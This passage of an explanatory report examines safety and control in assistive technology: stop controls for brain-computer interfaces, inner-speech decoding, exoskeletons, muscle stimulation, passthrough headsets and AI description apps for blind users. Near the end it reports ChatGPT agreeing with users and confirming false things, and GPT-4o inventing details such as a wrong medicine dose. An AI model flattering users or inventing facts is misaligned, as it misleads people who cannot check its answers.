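| Carer's switch | Yes | Someone close by who is watching |

An eye switch is probably the best first choice for someone who still controls their eyes. *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* describes an experiment in which seven able-bodied people used a motorised arm brace to drink from a cup, starting each step with either an eye movement or an EEG signal. They started 75 per cent of the steps within 1.9 seconds using their eyes and within 4.1 seconds using EEG. At a = 0.7, the arm in the soup example would travel about 8 cm in the shorter time and 16 cm in the longer. The experiment measured how quickly healthy people started movements, so stopping times for paralysed users could be quite different.

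Illness can take away a patient's ability to use a stop control, whether it relies on eye movement or brain signals. Vansteensel and colleagues (2024) followed a woman with ALS who used an implanted BCI at home for seven years. She relied on it more as she lost control of her eye tracker, until the BCI also became unreliable. They found no technical fault, but her brain signals had weakened and scans showed that her brain had shrunk. A clinic therefore has to keep testing whether a patient can still use the stop control, and have another ready before the first one fails.

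A dedicated brain signal can work without any movement, but false alarms are a problem. Pfurtscheller and colleagues (2010) had six people operate a powered hand brace by looking at flickering lights. Adding a switch that let users turn on the lights only when needed, by imagining a movement, cut unwanted activations during rest from 5.4 to 1.5 a minute. A stop signal with the lower false-alarm rate would still interrupt the user nearly 90 times an hour.

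The brain also responds when a person sees a machine make a mistake, and EEG can detect this response within a fraction of a second. The user only has to notice the error. Ferrez and Millán (2008) tested five healthy volunteers and correctly classified 79 per cent of errors and 84 per cent of correct actions. If 100 of a robotic arm's 1,000 movements are wrong, a detector this accurate catches 79 of them but also raises about 144 false alarms, so only about a third of its alarms are real. That is too unreliable for an emergency stop, but it could be good enough to lower the AI's share of control for a few seconds, because a false alarm would then only make the arm slower or less steady.

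A timeout can pause the device without a signal from the user. It can take effect after a fixed time or as soon as the user stops sending commands, although the second kind would fail if the decoder were stuck on one command. A robotic arm can usually hold its position safely during a pause. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* notes that continuous drone flight often requires a steady flow of commands. If the commands stop, the drone can't just switch off its motors and needs to hover or land by itself.

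A carer with a switch can see that the arm is about to spill the soup, but may not know that the user wanted water. Carers also face the vigilance problem that Mackworth found in radar observers, and most have other things to do. Sensors don't have this problem and can detect some of the same dangers. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that researchers have mainly used shared control for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. A wheelchair that stops before a staircase protects a user whose decoder has failed, but its sensors can't detect that it is heading for the wrong room.

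### Inner speech and the imagined password

A speech BCI may also pick up words that the user did not mean to say. Most speech BCIs require the user to try to speak aloud, which is tiring for someone with weak muscles. Kunz and colleagues tested whether people could imagine speaking instead. Three of their four participants had ALS and the fourth had had a stroke. All four had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement.

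Imagined words produced patterns similar to those of attempted words, but weaker. Three participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned them into text in real time. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it was 14, 24 and 33 per cent for the three participants. For the two who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it ranged from 26 to 54 per cent. Even at 26 per cent, only about 5 per cent of ten-word sentences would be entirely correct if each word had the same independent chance of being wrong. These participants nevertheless preferred imagined speech because it took less physical effort and looked more natural.

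Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that participants hadn't been asked to produce. In one test, a participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could partly decode the sequence from a speech area, probably because she was repeating the directions to herself. They couldn't do this when she had to remember only one arrow, or a drawing made of lines. In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

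The decoder was much less successful with free thought. When participants thought about a favourite film quote, for example, it produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. So the BCI could not follow someone's train of thought, but it might pick up a telephone number that they were repeating to themselves.

A BCI could also decode speech that the user only hears. For one participant, the researchers identified which of seven words she was listening to with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent when she tried to say them. The analysis covered only single words, so it doesn't show that a BCI would transcribe a visitor's conversation. Still, developers should test their decoders while other people are talking.

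One protection is to train the decoder to ignore inner speech. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could partly decode imagined sentences. Kunz and colleagues therefore trained another decoder on both, labelling the imagined speech as silence. It suppressed imagined speech without getting worse at decoding attempted speech, partly because brain signals differ depending on whether the person intends to move. The researchers tested this only on recorded data.

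That method doesn't help people who want to communicate by imagined speech, so Kunz and colleagues also tested a decoder that stayed locked until the user imagined a password, the unlikely phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". In 98.75 per cent of real-time tests with one participant (79 of 80), the system correctly detected whether the participant had imagined the password. The confidence interval runs from 93.2 to almost 100 per cent.

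A password like this is more convincing as a privacy lock than as an emergency stop. A user who wants to speak can repeat the password if the system fails to recognise it. But when the user needs to stop a voice or a robotic arm, a failed attempt delays the stop, and the signal travels through the system that may be at fault. Accuracy measured in 80 tests is also weak evidence of how often the lock would open by mistake over a whole day of inner speech. A decoder that locked itself after a short silence would at least limit how much a mistaken opening could reveal.

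### Who wrote the sentence

A language model corrects the decoder by preferring sentences that people are more likely to say. In simplified form, it chooses the sentence with the highest score:

score = fit with the brain signal × how common the sentence is

Suppose a user tries to say "Call Dan". The brain signal fits this three times as well as "Call Dad", but "Call Dad" is ten times as common according to the language model. The scores are then 3 for Dan and 10 for Dad, so the BCI produces the wrong name even though it read the brain signal correctly. Like a high value of a, a strong language model removes random errors but also overrides unusual intentions. An unusual sentence may be the one that matters most, for instance when a patient refuses a treatment that most people accept.

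The user can catch a wrong sentence if the text appears on a screen before the system speaks it. When two sentences have similar scores, the screen could show both, so that the user can choose the right one instead of starting again. Confirming the text takes longer if the user has to do it with a slow brain signal.

Checking a sentence slows conversation proportionally more when the sentence is short. Card and colleagues (2024) reported that a man with ALS, who also took part in the inner-speech research, conversed at about 32 words a minute by attempting to speak. A ten-word sentence takes about 19 seconds at that rate. If checking adds three seconds, his speed falls to 28 words a minute for a ten-word sentence and to 21 for a three-word reply, a loss of about a third. In the same study the decoder got up to 97.5 per cent of words right, so at best about three-quarters of ten-word sentences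 would need no correction. Users could reasonably skip the check in casual conversation and use it when talking to a doctor or lawyer.

Most evidence on what users think of AI completion comes from people who type with their eyes or other aids, and it may not carry over fully to BCIs. In Cai and colleagues (2024), two people with ALS typed abbreviations that a language model expanded into full sentences, and they wrote 29 to 60 per cent faster than before. Valencia and colleagues (2023) showed 12 users of communication devices several ways a language model could write or extend their messages. The users welcomed the saving in time and effort but wanted the text to reflect their own style and preferences. People who speak through a machine may care more about this than other users of predictive text, because everything they say to others passes through the machine.

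BCI users have described assistance differently. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* quotes a participant saying of a new cursor decoder that "it just glided where I wanted it to go". Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports that Nancy Smith, who was paralysed in a car crash and later used an implant to play an on-screen piano, felt as if the piano were playing itself. Both systems did what the user wanted, so feeling in control is a poor test of how much the software contributed. If a user later denied having said something, a log that kept the decoded signal separate from the AI's changes would be better evidence.

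Checking the decoded words becomes harder when they are instructions to another AI. CHIP.pl describes a Neuralink participant who gave commands to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. If a decoding error changes the name in "Send it to Dan", the agent may send a private file to the wrong person. Even if the user confirms the sentence, the agent may misunderstand it. In one experiment, people overseeing an AI agent missed most of its silent mistakes. It would be sensible for the system to show the user the recipient and the file, and to require a separate confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

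### Human trials in late 2026

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved the start of LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. The implant is still experimental, and a pivotal trial is meant to provide the main evidence for permission to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS may be eligible, but that Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would run.

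Neuralink says that more than 30 people have taken part in its research, up from 21 in January. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, lists trials in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. The trials cover speech and the control of computers and robotic arms. In the speech trial, VOICE, a participant used Grok and telephoned his wife with a synthetic voice. CHIP.pl notes that these functions are prototypes tested with one person, and that Neuralink has not published detailed figures on their speed, accuracy or reliability.

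Neuralink has published more about cursor control. Several participants reached 8 to 10 bits per second, about the rate of an able-bodied person using a mouse. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Neuralink also claims to have recorded no serious adverse events related to the device. The first participant's electrode threads partly pulled out of his brain. After the company made changes to prevent this, the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 people.

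Bits per second measure how well a user can give commands, but not how often the device acts when the user isn't trying to give one. One participant uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, so even one false activation an hour could mean up to 17 unwanted clicks or words a day. LINK could count activations while participants rest, listen or talk to themselves, and record how long they take to stop a wrong action, including when the signal is poor.

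## Exoskeletons and muscle stimulation that move the wearer

An exoskeleton is a powered frame strapped to the body, with motors that apply force to the wearer's joints. Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) moves the body using the wearer's own muscles. Electrodes on the skin send short pulses of current to the nerves underneath, and the muscles contract. Physiotherapists use both to help people move again after an injury. Some warehouse workers wear exoskeletons for lifting, and researchers have used EMS to teach drumming.

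The wearer usually feels the movement as it happens but may be unable to resist it. An exoskeleton's motors can be stronger than the wearer's muscles. A stimulated muscle contracts without a command from the brain, so the wearer can resist only by tensing the opposing muscle. People with a spinal cord injury may neither feel nor resist what a device does to their legs.

### Moving a finger before its owner does

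A muscle stimulator can move a person's finger faster than the person can react, and the person may still feel responsible for the movement. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, asked 12 people to tap a target with their ring finger as soon as it appeared on a touchscreen. Without stimulation, they took 267 milliseconds on average. Each person also did 50 trials in which a single pulse bent the finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. After every tap, participants rated the movement from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

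When the pulse came almost exactly with the target, taps were very fast but the average rating was only 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds after the target, the rating was 6.81, but the stimulation no longer saved any time. Between these extremes the ratings fell along a curve, which can be written as

A = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (gain − 77.6)))

where A is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the gain is the number of milliseconds saved. Converted back to the original scale, the curve gives these values:

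| Time gained | Rating predicted by the curve (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | 5.7 |
| 40 ms | 4.9 |
| 80 ms | 3.9 |
| 120 ms | 3.0 |
| 160 ms | 2.2 |

Kasahara and colleagues recommend a gain of 80 milliseconds as the best compromise. That is roughly the midpoint of the curve, where people have lost about half of the feeling. The midpoint varied between people and was near 120 milliseconds for two participants.

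*Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* (Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, 2021) replicated the first study with 18 people and a more precise touch sensor, and found a smaller gain. At 40 milliseconds, 15 of the 18 stayed above the midpoint. The researchers think the better equipment probably explains the difference, so 40 milliseconds is the safer figure for a designer to use.

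### Feeling in control and being in control

Researchers measure the sense of agency, the experience of causing one's own movement, in two main ways. They ask people about it, as Kasahara's team did, or they use an illusion of time called intentional binding. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (2019) explains that people perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than an involuntary movement and the same effect.

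In the original experiment, by Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), a tone followed each key press after 250 milliseconds. When people pressed the key themselves, they perceived the press 15 milliseconds late and the tone 46 milliseconds early, so the gap seemed to last 189 milliseconds. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the gap seemed to last 308 milliseconds.

The two measures may capture different things. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) treats the interval estimate as a sign of an immediate feeling and the spoken answer as a reflective judgement. Its second experiment collected both while people pressed keys to make a computer move a game character. Intentional binding is harder to use with EMS because the stimulator may make the person's finger tap the screen first, and the person may then press again. It would be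 unclear which press seemed closer to its effect, so Kasahara's team relied on ratings.

Neither method measures whether the person could have prevented the movement. This matters because intention can affect the feeling even when effort makes no measurable difference to the movement. In a second experiment by Kasahara and colleagues, with 12 new participants, the stimulator fired 160 milliseconds after the target appeared, and participants either tried to tap or relaxed and let the finger move. Reaction times did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the stimulator probably moved the finger in both. But participants who relaxed gave an average rating of 1.1, and those who tried to tap gave significantly higher ratings.

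Participants also made the opposite error, though to a smaller degree. In another condition, they tapped by themselves while a weak current made their skin tingle without moving the finger. They rated these taps 6.4 on average, so a few people doubted movements that were entirely their own.

The time condition explains why someone in this experiment could not have refused. The pulse bends the finger within about 40 milliseconds. A person who changed their mind when they felt the tingling would need several times that long to react, and by then the finger would have touched the screen. The participants always wanted to tap, so the experiment could not test what happens when the device acts against a person's decision.

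Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, describe a stimulator that starts only after the wearer's own muscle becomes active. Sensors on the skin detect the electrical activity that precedes a contraction, and the device then completes the contraction faster than the muscle would have. Someone who decides against moving should therefore not set it off. The system adds a delay of only 290 microseconds, and Tanaka and colleagues report that it preserved agency in trials in which participants had to decide whether to move at all. The device can't help people whose muscles no longer receive signals from the brain, and it would speed up impulsive movements.

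In the 2021 study, people reacted about 8 milliseconds faster after they had taken the stimulator off, but only if they had trained with the timing that preserved their feeling of agency. A therapist may therefore want patients to feel that a movement was theirs. That feeling is a drawback for safety, however, because someone who believes they made a wrong movement themselves has no reason to stop the device.

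### An AI model that picks the muscles

Earlier EMS systems could only play back movements that someone had programmed, such as shaking a spray can. Ho, Nith and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Muscle Stimulation*, built one that works out the movements for objects it has no program for. Its wearer has smart glasses with a camera and a suit that tracks body position and contains the electrodes. Opening an unfamiliar window works like this:

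1. The wearer says "EMS, help me open this window". The system collects a picture from the glasses, the wearer's posture and the location, for example Germany, where many windows tilt open.
2. GPT-4.1, an AI model that handles text and images, writes a short description of how to open the window. Separate software identifies which hand is holding what, because language models tend to assume that people are right-handed.
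3. The model turns the description into movements of particular limbs and picks matching stimulations from a fixed list.
4. A program with ordinary written rules checks each stimulation against the limits of human joints and the wearer's current posture.
5. The system reads out which parts of the body it will move and waits for the wearer to say "EMS, continue".
6. After each movement it takes another picture and decides whether to go on, skip a step or repeat one, up to five times.

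The fourth step matters most for safety. For the window, the model generated an instruction to turn the wrist by 180 degrees, which no wrist can do. The rules block an impossible movement or spread it over other joints. If an instruction requires 45 degrees and the wrist has only 14 left, the elbow supplies the remaining 31. In a test with 12 tasks, only versions without these rules produced movements beyond the limits of a joint. But the rules don't account for the object, so they would allow a comfortable movement that pushed a knife towards the other hand.

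The wearer can stop the system by saying "EMS stop" or by moving against the stimulation. It also stops automatically if the joint hasn't moved for three seconds. The stop functions run separately from the AI's planning, so a stalled language model should not block them. They still depend on speech recognition or motion tracking, so they fall short of the local interruption that the treadmill key provides. A switch that physically disconnects the electrodes would help, but it would have to be within reach of a hand that the device is moving.

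Asking the wearer to confirm a movement gives them less control than it seems to. A message like "I will move fingers and arm" doesn't include the direction or force, so the wearer can unknowingly approve a wrong plan. The system can also preview a plan with a current too weak to move the limb, which would at least let the wearer feel which muscles it is about to use.

Ho and colleagues tested how people cope with wrong instructions. Twelve participants each did six tasks, and in five of these the first set of stimulations contained a deliberate error, such as shaking the left hand while the spray can was in the right. Participants completed 92 per cent of all trials. In 28 per cent of the trials that began with an error and ended in success, they worked around the error without asking for new instructions. In most of the others, they noticed that something was wrong and asked the system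 for new instructions.

These participants did much better than the people overseeing an AI agent in *Looks Fine to Me*. One said that the body's intuitions "help notice errors right away". But the conditions were favourable, because the errors were harmless, the participants were 25 on average, and the instructions had been prepared in advance. An experimenter listened for the voice commands and triggered the responses, so the study did not test whether the software would have recognised "stop". Some participants let the wrong movement finish before judging the result, which was safe with a pill bottle but would not be with a saw.

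Without prepared instructions, the system took 23.6 seconds on average to produce a plan. That is too slow to catch a falling cup, but in most household tasks a delay before anything moves is harmless and leaves time to check the plan.

### How an exoskeleton follows the wearer

An exoskeleton can't take 23 seconds to plan a step. Many exoskeletons for people with paralysed legs avoid planning by playing back a preset step when the wearer leans forward or presses a button, and the wearer uses crutches for balance. Exoskeletons for people who can walk have to continuously infer what the wearer is doing.

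*Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation* (Molinaro et al., 2024) describes a hip and knee exoskeleton controlled by a neural network. Sensors on the frame and the body measure joint angles and movement. The network uses recent readings to estimate the joint moment, which is the turning force the wearer's muscles are producing at each joint. The motors add a share of that force in the same direction. The controller does not have to identify whether the wearer is walking, climbing or lifting, so it avoids the sudden changes in behaviour that occur when a device mistakes one activity for another.

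Across 28 activities, the estimates accounted for an average of 83 per cent of the variation in the joint moments. In ten activities that included walking, running and lifting a weight, the exoskeleton reduced the wearer's effort by 5.3 to 19.7 per cent compared with wearing the same frame while it applied no force. It is easier to show a reduction against that baseline than against wearing no frame at all. The participants were able-bodied, so the results provide little evidence about people who could not recover from a wrong push.

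If the knee needs 50 newton metres and the frame supplies a fifth of that, the muscles have to produce the other 40. If the network gets the direction wrong, the frame pushes 10 newton metres the other way and the muscles have to produce 60. A healthy person will stumble at worst. The frame's share of the torque is like the AI's share in the shared-control formula for brain-computer interfaces. For someone with paralysed legs, it is close to 100 per cent, so their muscles can't correct a mistake.

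A correct push can also come too late. At an ordinary walking pace, each leg swings forward for about 0.4 seconds. The knee bends in the first half of the swing and straightens in the second, ready to take the body's weight. If a push to bend the knee comes 0.2 seconds late, it works against the straightening, and the knee may buckle when the wearer lands on that leg.

Delay matters even when the wearer is standing still, because a body that has begun to tip over tips faster and faster. A rough model is a rigid pole with its weight one metre above the ground. Starting at rest with a lean of 2 degrees, it leans 3 degrees after 0.3 seconds, 5 after half a second and about 23 after one second. The correction needed grows with the lean, so a motor strong enough to restore balance early may be too weak half a second later.

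Beck and colleagues (2023) disturbed the balance of people standing in ankle exoskeletons. Balance improved by 9 per cent when the device pushed before the wearer's own reaction began, but not when it pushed at the same time as that reaction. An exoskeleton that prevents falls therefore has to act before its wearer knows anything is wrong.

### Falls and fractures

Miller, Zimmermann and Herbert (2016) combined 14 studies of powered exoskeletons, which included 111 people with spinal cord injuries. During training, 4.4 per cent of them fell and 3.4 per cent broke a bone. All the falls happened with an early model while the wearer was attached to a safety tether, and none caused an injury.

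The fractures therefore seem to have had other causes. Bones that no longer carry weight become thin, and a frame whose joints don't line up with the wearer's can strain those bones at every step. Bass and colleagues (2020) describe a wheelchair user with a long-standing spinal cord injury who broke both heel bones after walking in an exoskeleton. Wearers without feeling in their legs can't watch for this danger themselves, because they get no pain to warn them. Bone density scans before training, careful fitting and sensors that measure force where the frame meets the leg protect them better.

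These figures come from a small number of people who mostly trained on flat indoor floors with staff nearby. The figures are a poor guide to the risk at home, where there may be rugs or pets in the way and nobody to help.

### Stopping in mid-step

If a stop button cuts all power to an exoskeleton and its joints stop supporting a paralysed wearer, the wearer's hips can drop 45 centimetres, to about the height of a chair, in as little as 0.3 seconds. Crutches and friction in the joints would slow the fall, but hardly enough for a helper to react. If a brake in the joints limits the descent to 15 centimetres a second, the same drop takes three seconds. An electric motor can provide some of this braking without a battery, because it resists being turned when its terminals are connected to each other.

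Locking the joints keeps a standing wearer upright. In the middle of a step, it leaves them on one leg with the other stuck in the air. The safe state therefore depends on where the wearer is in the step when the fault occurs, and the alternatives suit different moments:

| Response | When it is useful | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | The wearer is sitting or lying down | The legs fold if the wearer is standing |
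| Lock the joints | Both feet are on the ground | The wearer can't step to regain balance |
| Finish the step, then lock | The sensors and controller still work | The faulty controller may be the one finishing the step |
| Lower the wearer slowly | The battery fails or the wearer feels faint | There may be nothing to sit on, or the wearer may tip over |
| Limit the force | The controller has misjudged the movement | The frame may be too weak to hold the wearer up |
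| Release the joints or straps by hand | The wearer is down and a motor has jammed | Releasing a joint that carries weight causes a fall |

Force limits work best for people who can stand by themselves, because the designer can keep the motors weaker than the wearer's muscles, so the wearer can always overrule the frame by resisting it. A frame that carries a paralysed person has to be strong. An 80-kilogram wearer whose weight is 20 centimetres behind the knees in a half-crouch needs about 160 newton metres across both knees to avoid sinking. A limit low enough to protect thin bones in every position might be too low to hold the wearer up in that crouch. The limit should therefore vary with posture, and a circuit outside the learned controller should enforce it.

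The stop button on a walking exoskeleton should start a sequence that puts the raised foot down, locks the joints, and then lowers the wearer when the wearer or a helper requests it. A simple backup controller must be able to run this sequence if the main controller fails. The manual release is a last resort for getting someone out of an exoskeleton that no longer responds.

Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) is easier to stop, since a muscle relaxes within a fraction of a second once the current ends. Stopping may still cause harm, depending on what the muscle was doing. For example, the wearer could be scalded if their hand lets go of a full saucepan, whereas dropping a pill bottle is harmless.

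### Consent, calibration and withdrawal

Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, list what researchers in this field still can't do. The list comes from a five-day workshop where 24 invited experts collected and sorted 118 problems. The paper offers informed opinion about priorities, but no measurements of how often anything goes wrong. The organisers acknowledge that they could invite only people they knew or could find online, and say future workshops could include specialists in physiotherapy, ethics and policy.

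Calibration is the most technical of these problems. The same current can produce a gentle contraction in one person and an excessive one in another, depending on their muscle, fat and old injuries. The right setting can also change during use, so someone has to know when to recalibrate. According to Mueller and colleagues, automatic calibration methods are still at an early stage. They add that exoskeletons are often built for a symmetrical body and a normal gait, and so may fit worst on some of the people who need them most. A force limit tested on one wearer may therefore be unsafe for another.

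The paper suggests a kill switch for every such system as a relatively easy first step toward protecting consent. The calculations above show that it isn't easy for an exoskeleton, because a wearer who withdraws consent in mid-step still has to be set down safely. A switch also doesn't protect the wearer from pressure by other people. The paper gives the example of a device that lifts a typist's hands off the keyboard to enforce breaks, which an employer could override before a deadline. A worker who can switch off a lifting exoskeleton may not feel free to do so if the day's quota is based on using it.

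Handing control back to the wearer is difficult even when everyone agrees to it. A recovering patient should do more of the walking each week, but a device that reduces its help against the patient's wishes overrules them for their own good. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a physiotherapist should take part in that decision, but leave the question open. They also warn that people using an exoskeleton to lift may gradually move to heavier loads without noticing, and misjudge a weight as a result.

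Manufacturers sometimes stop supporting a device that its wearer still uses. In 2024, 404 Media reported that Lifeward, which makes the ReWalk exoskeleton, had declined to repair the one used by Michael Straight, a paralysed former jockey, because it was more than five years old. The fault was in the battery wiring of the watch that controlled it. Lifeward fixed it after his complaint became public. A kill switch lets a wearer stop a malfunctioning device, but Straight needed a right to have his repaired.

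## Smart glasses and headsets that change what the wearer perceives

Smart glasses and headsets change what the wearer sees and hears before deciding how to move, but they don't move the wearer's body. If a headset shows a wrong picture, the wearer uses that same picture to judge whether anything is wrong and whether to take the headset off.

### Adding to the view or replacing it

Optical see-through glasses have a partly transparent screen that adds text or graphics to the wearer's view of the real world. A video passthrough headset, such as the Apple Vision Pro or Meta Quest 3, covers the eyes with opaque screens that show live video from cameras on its front. This lets virtual objects completely hide real ones, as Solbach, Goyal and colleagues explain in *Passthrough Rigidity* (2026).

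If see-through glasses crash, the wearer can still see the road, but a crash in a passthrough headset, which shows the surroundings on camera video, may make the picture go black, distort or freeze. In *Through the Expert's Eyes* (2025), a study of training in mixed reality (virtual objects combined with real surroundings), researchers had to restart the application for three participants because the passthrough picture had become distorted.

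A black screen is obvious. A frozen picture becomes obvious when the wearer turns their head, but someone standing still and waiting for a gap in traffic could mistake a frozen picture of an empty road for a live view. A delay is harder to notice. In outdoor tests of *ARCAS* (2025), a collision warning system, pedestrians walked at about 1.2 metres per second and an e-scooter approached at 3.2. At those speeds, if the two are heading towards each other and the picture is half a second old, the scooter is about 2.2 metres closer than it looks.

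Headsets can also be designed to alter what the wearer sees. *Reality Promises* (2025) describes a system that hides a robot from the wearer while it moves objects around the room. To the wearer, something virtual appears to move them. In *SwitchAR* (2025), researchers replaced the live view with a 3D reconstruction of the same surroundings, and none of the 20 participants noticed the switch. They still couldn't detect it in a second run, after being told about it. A car that arrived after the surroundings were scanned would be missing from such a reconstruction.

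### What a working headset costs

Seeing through cameras has drawbacks even when nothing fails. Solbach and colleagues asked 110 people, mostly students, to copy objects made of coloured blocks, half the time with natural sight and half through a Quest 3 headset. With the headset, they were almost as accurate but took an average of 102 seconds instead of 87. They also turned their heads more slowly, at an average of 33 degrees per second instead of 133, and kept their gaze closer to the centre of the view, which the researchers interpret as caution.

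The headset was also heavier than the eye-tracking glasses worn in the other condition, so the camera picture may not explain the whole difference. *When AR Hinders Performance* (Javaheri, Fortes Rey and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison. Twenty people took a standard test of putting small pegs into holes. Scores fell on every part of the test with the Vision Pro, but only on the left-hand part with the HoloLens 2, a see-through headset. Weight alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

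Neither experiment took place near traffic. Someone who turns their head more slowly might notice a cyclist later, but that needs a separate test.

### Distraction and false information

A display can distract its wearer even with accurate content, and can mislead a wearer who is paying full attention. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested both effects in *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks*, with 21 people who sat and viewed a monitor through a passthrough headset.

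In the first task, participants had to click as soon as a red box on the monitor turned green. The researchers sometimes made a virtual box appear in front of the real one. They counted a click as late if it was unusually slow compared with clicks in an earlier round without virtual boxes.

| Virtual box | Real box | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Still red | 15 of 21 clicked too early |
| Red | Still red | 6 of 21 clicked too early |
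| Green | Turning green | 14 of 21 clicked late |
| Red | Turning green | 16 of 21 clicked late |

The first row shows that false information can trigger the wrong action. In the third row, the virtual box had the right colour at the right time, yet it delayed almost as many people as the wrong colour did. An accurate display can therefore still slow people down.

The manipulation also affected clicks made when no virtual box appeared. In the same round, 33 of these 84 clicks (39 per cent) were late, compared with about 6 per cent in the earlier round. People who had become wary seem to have needed more time even for true signals. This matters for the time condition because a wearer who has learned to distrust a display may react more slowly to a real emergency.

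The second task was to memorise a sequence of flashing buttons. At the fourth level, 12 people failed while the headset played phone sounds, compared with two in the round without them. In the third task, participants counted virtual playing cards while an instruction to raise a hand appeared on the monitor. The text grew larger and finally flashed, but 13 of the 21 participants reacted only after the cards had gone. Those 13 included ten of the 16 who had been told to stay aware of their surroundings, so the reminder hardly helped, as in the vigilance research.

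Most participants noticed something odd but misjudged the cause. Of the 20 whose interviews survived, 14 first assumed a glitch, and some thought the virtual boxes were there to help them. Two worked out the purpose of the study and were still affected.

These results are early evidence. The participants were young and seated, the manipulations came in a fixed order, and no round included harmless virtual content for comparison. The virtual boxes were deliberately misaligned and partly transparent, so more convincing boxes might have misled more people.

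*Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao et al., 2026) tested more realistic fakes on 26 people who wore a Vision Pro and moved around a room. When virtual flowers made a waste bin look like a flowerpot, 22 people gave up looking for the bin. Eleven participants could tell that the flowers were virtual but assumed that the whole pot was too, so recognising the fake didn't help them see the bin.

In another task, 23 people walked around virtual obstacles such as a folding table, although only three thought the obstacles were real. One participant explained that an obstacle "might be hiding something real underneath". This was a sensible precaution in a room the researchers had cleared of hazards, but on a pavement the same detour could lead into the road.

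No participant in this study initially suspected an attack either. People may trust an experimenter more than an unfamiliar app, but they are also used to glitches at home. Touch was the most reliable way to tell real objects from virtual ones. A wearer can touch a table to check it, but not a traffic light or an approaching car.

### Walking and working with a display

Wearers can miss hazards even when they see the world directly. *Analyzing the Impact of Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Displays on Workers' Safety* (2025) reports a test in which people did industrial tasks among simulated hazards. In the storage room, they hit their heads 1.20 times on average with the Trimble XR10, a see-through headset built into a hard hat. The average was 0.25 with a smaller head-worn display, and nobody hit their head when using a phone.

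The number of head strikes varied widely among people wearing the Trimble headset, so a few wearers probably account for much of the average. The researchers suspect that the headset made it harder for people to judge where their heads were, and want future studies to consider its weight. The hard hat may also have left wearers less room under low objects. Unlike the headset, a phone is something people can lower while they duck.

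Smaller displays seem to cause fewer problems. *Positioning Monocular Optical See Through Head Worn Displays in Glasses* (2025) cites research in which very short notifications on smart glasses did not interfere with people's vision while they walked. It also cites evidence that people stay more aware of their surroundings with smart glasses than with a phone.

Some glasses are meant to warn of hazards, and a single accuracy score is a poor measure of how well they do it. If 10 of 1,000 moments on a walk are dangerous, glasses that never warn are right 99 per cent of the time. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, therefore recommends reporting missed hazards and false alarms separately, along with the warning delay and the wearer's reaction time. A missed hazard can result in immediate injury, while false alarms distract the wearer and gradually lead them to ignore warnings.

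### Descriptions the wearer cannot check by eye

Blind people use AI to describe photos and live video from a phone or smart glasses. For many of them, it replaces a sighted helper, who may not be available. A blind user who doubts a description can't check it by looking at the object, as a sighted wearer could, and needs another way to verify it.

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind or low-vision people spent two weeks using a description app that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. They took photos, received a one-sentence description of each, and could then ask questions.

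About 92 per cent of the app's first descriptions contained no invented details. Its answers to questions were much worse, with 22.2 per cent of questions answered incorrectly and 10.8 per cent declined. When the questions concerned text or graphics, 34.6 per cent of the answers contained something invented. Some of these errors were hard to notice, such as a medicine dose given as 200 milligrams instead of 100. Participants still rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average. The good first descriptions may have led them to expect equally good answers.

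The data come from October to December 2024, so newer models may make fewer mistakes. The researchers also told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, which probably kept some of the riskiest questions out of the study.

Helping a blind person cross a road is harder for an AI assistant than reading them a label, because the scene keeps changing. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, observed eight blind or visually impaired people using ChatGPT with live video. It answered questions about still scenes well, such as which of three chocolate bars contained the most cocoa. When things moved, it did not keep describing them, so participants had to ask repeatedly. It also tended to agree with users, which sometimes led it to confirm something false.

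Speech also adds a delay. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word answer takes four seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in that time. Many blind people listen to faster speech, but even at 300 words a minute, the car covers 28 metres before the answer ends. The AI also needs time to process the image. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) cites a test of reaching for objects in which a system running locally was faster than a cloud model and gave wrong directions less often.

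A detailed explanation can make a wrong answer about a crossing more convincing. *OmniAcc* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o wrongly concluded that a blurred road image showed a crosswalk. Its answer described parallel white rectangles and mentioned that the blur made them hard to identify. Someone who heard only the conclusion would not have learned about that doubt.

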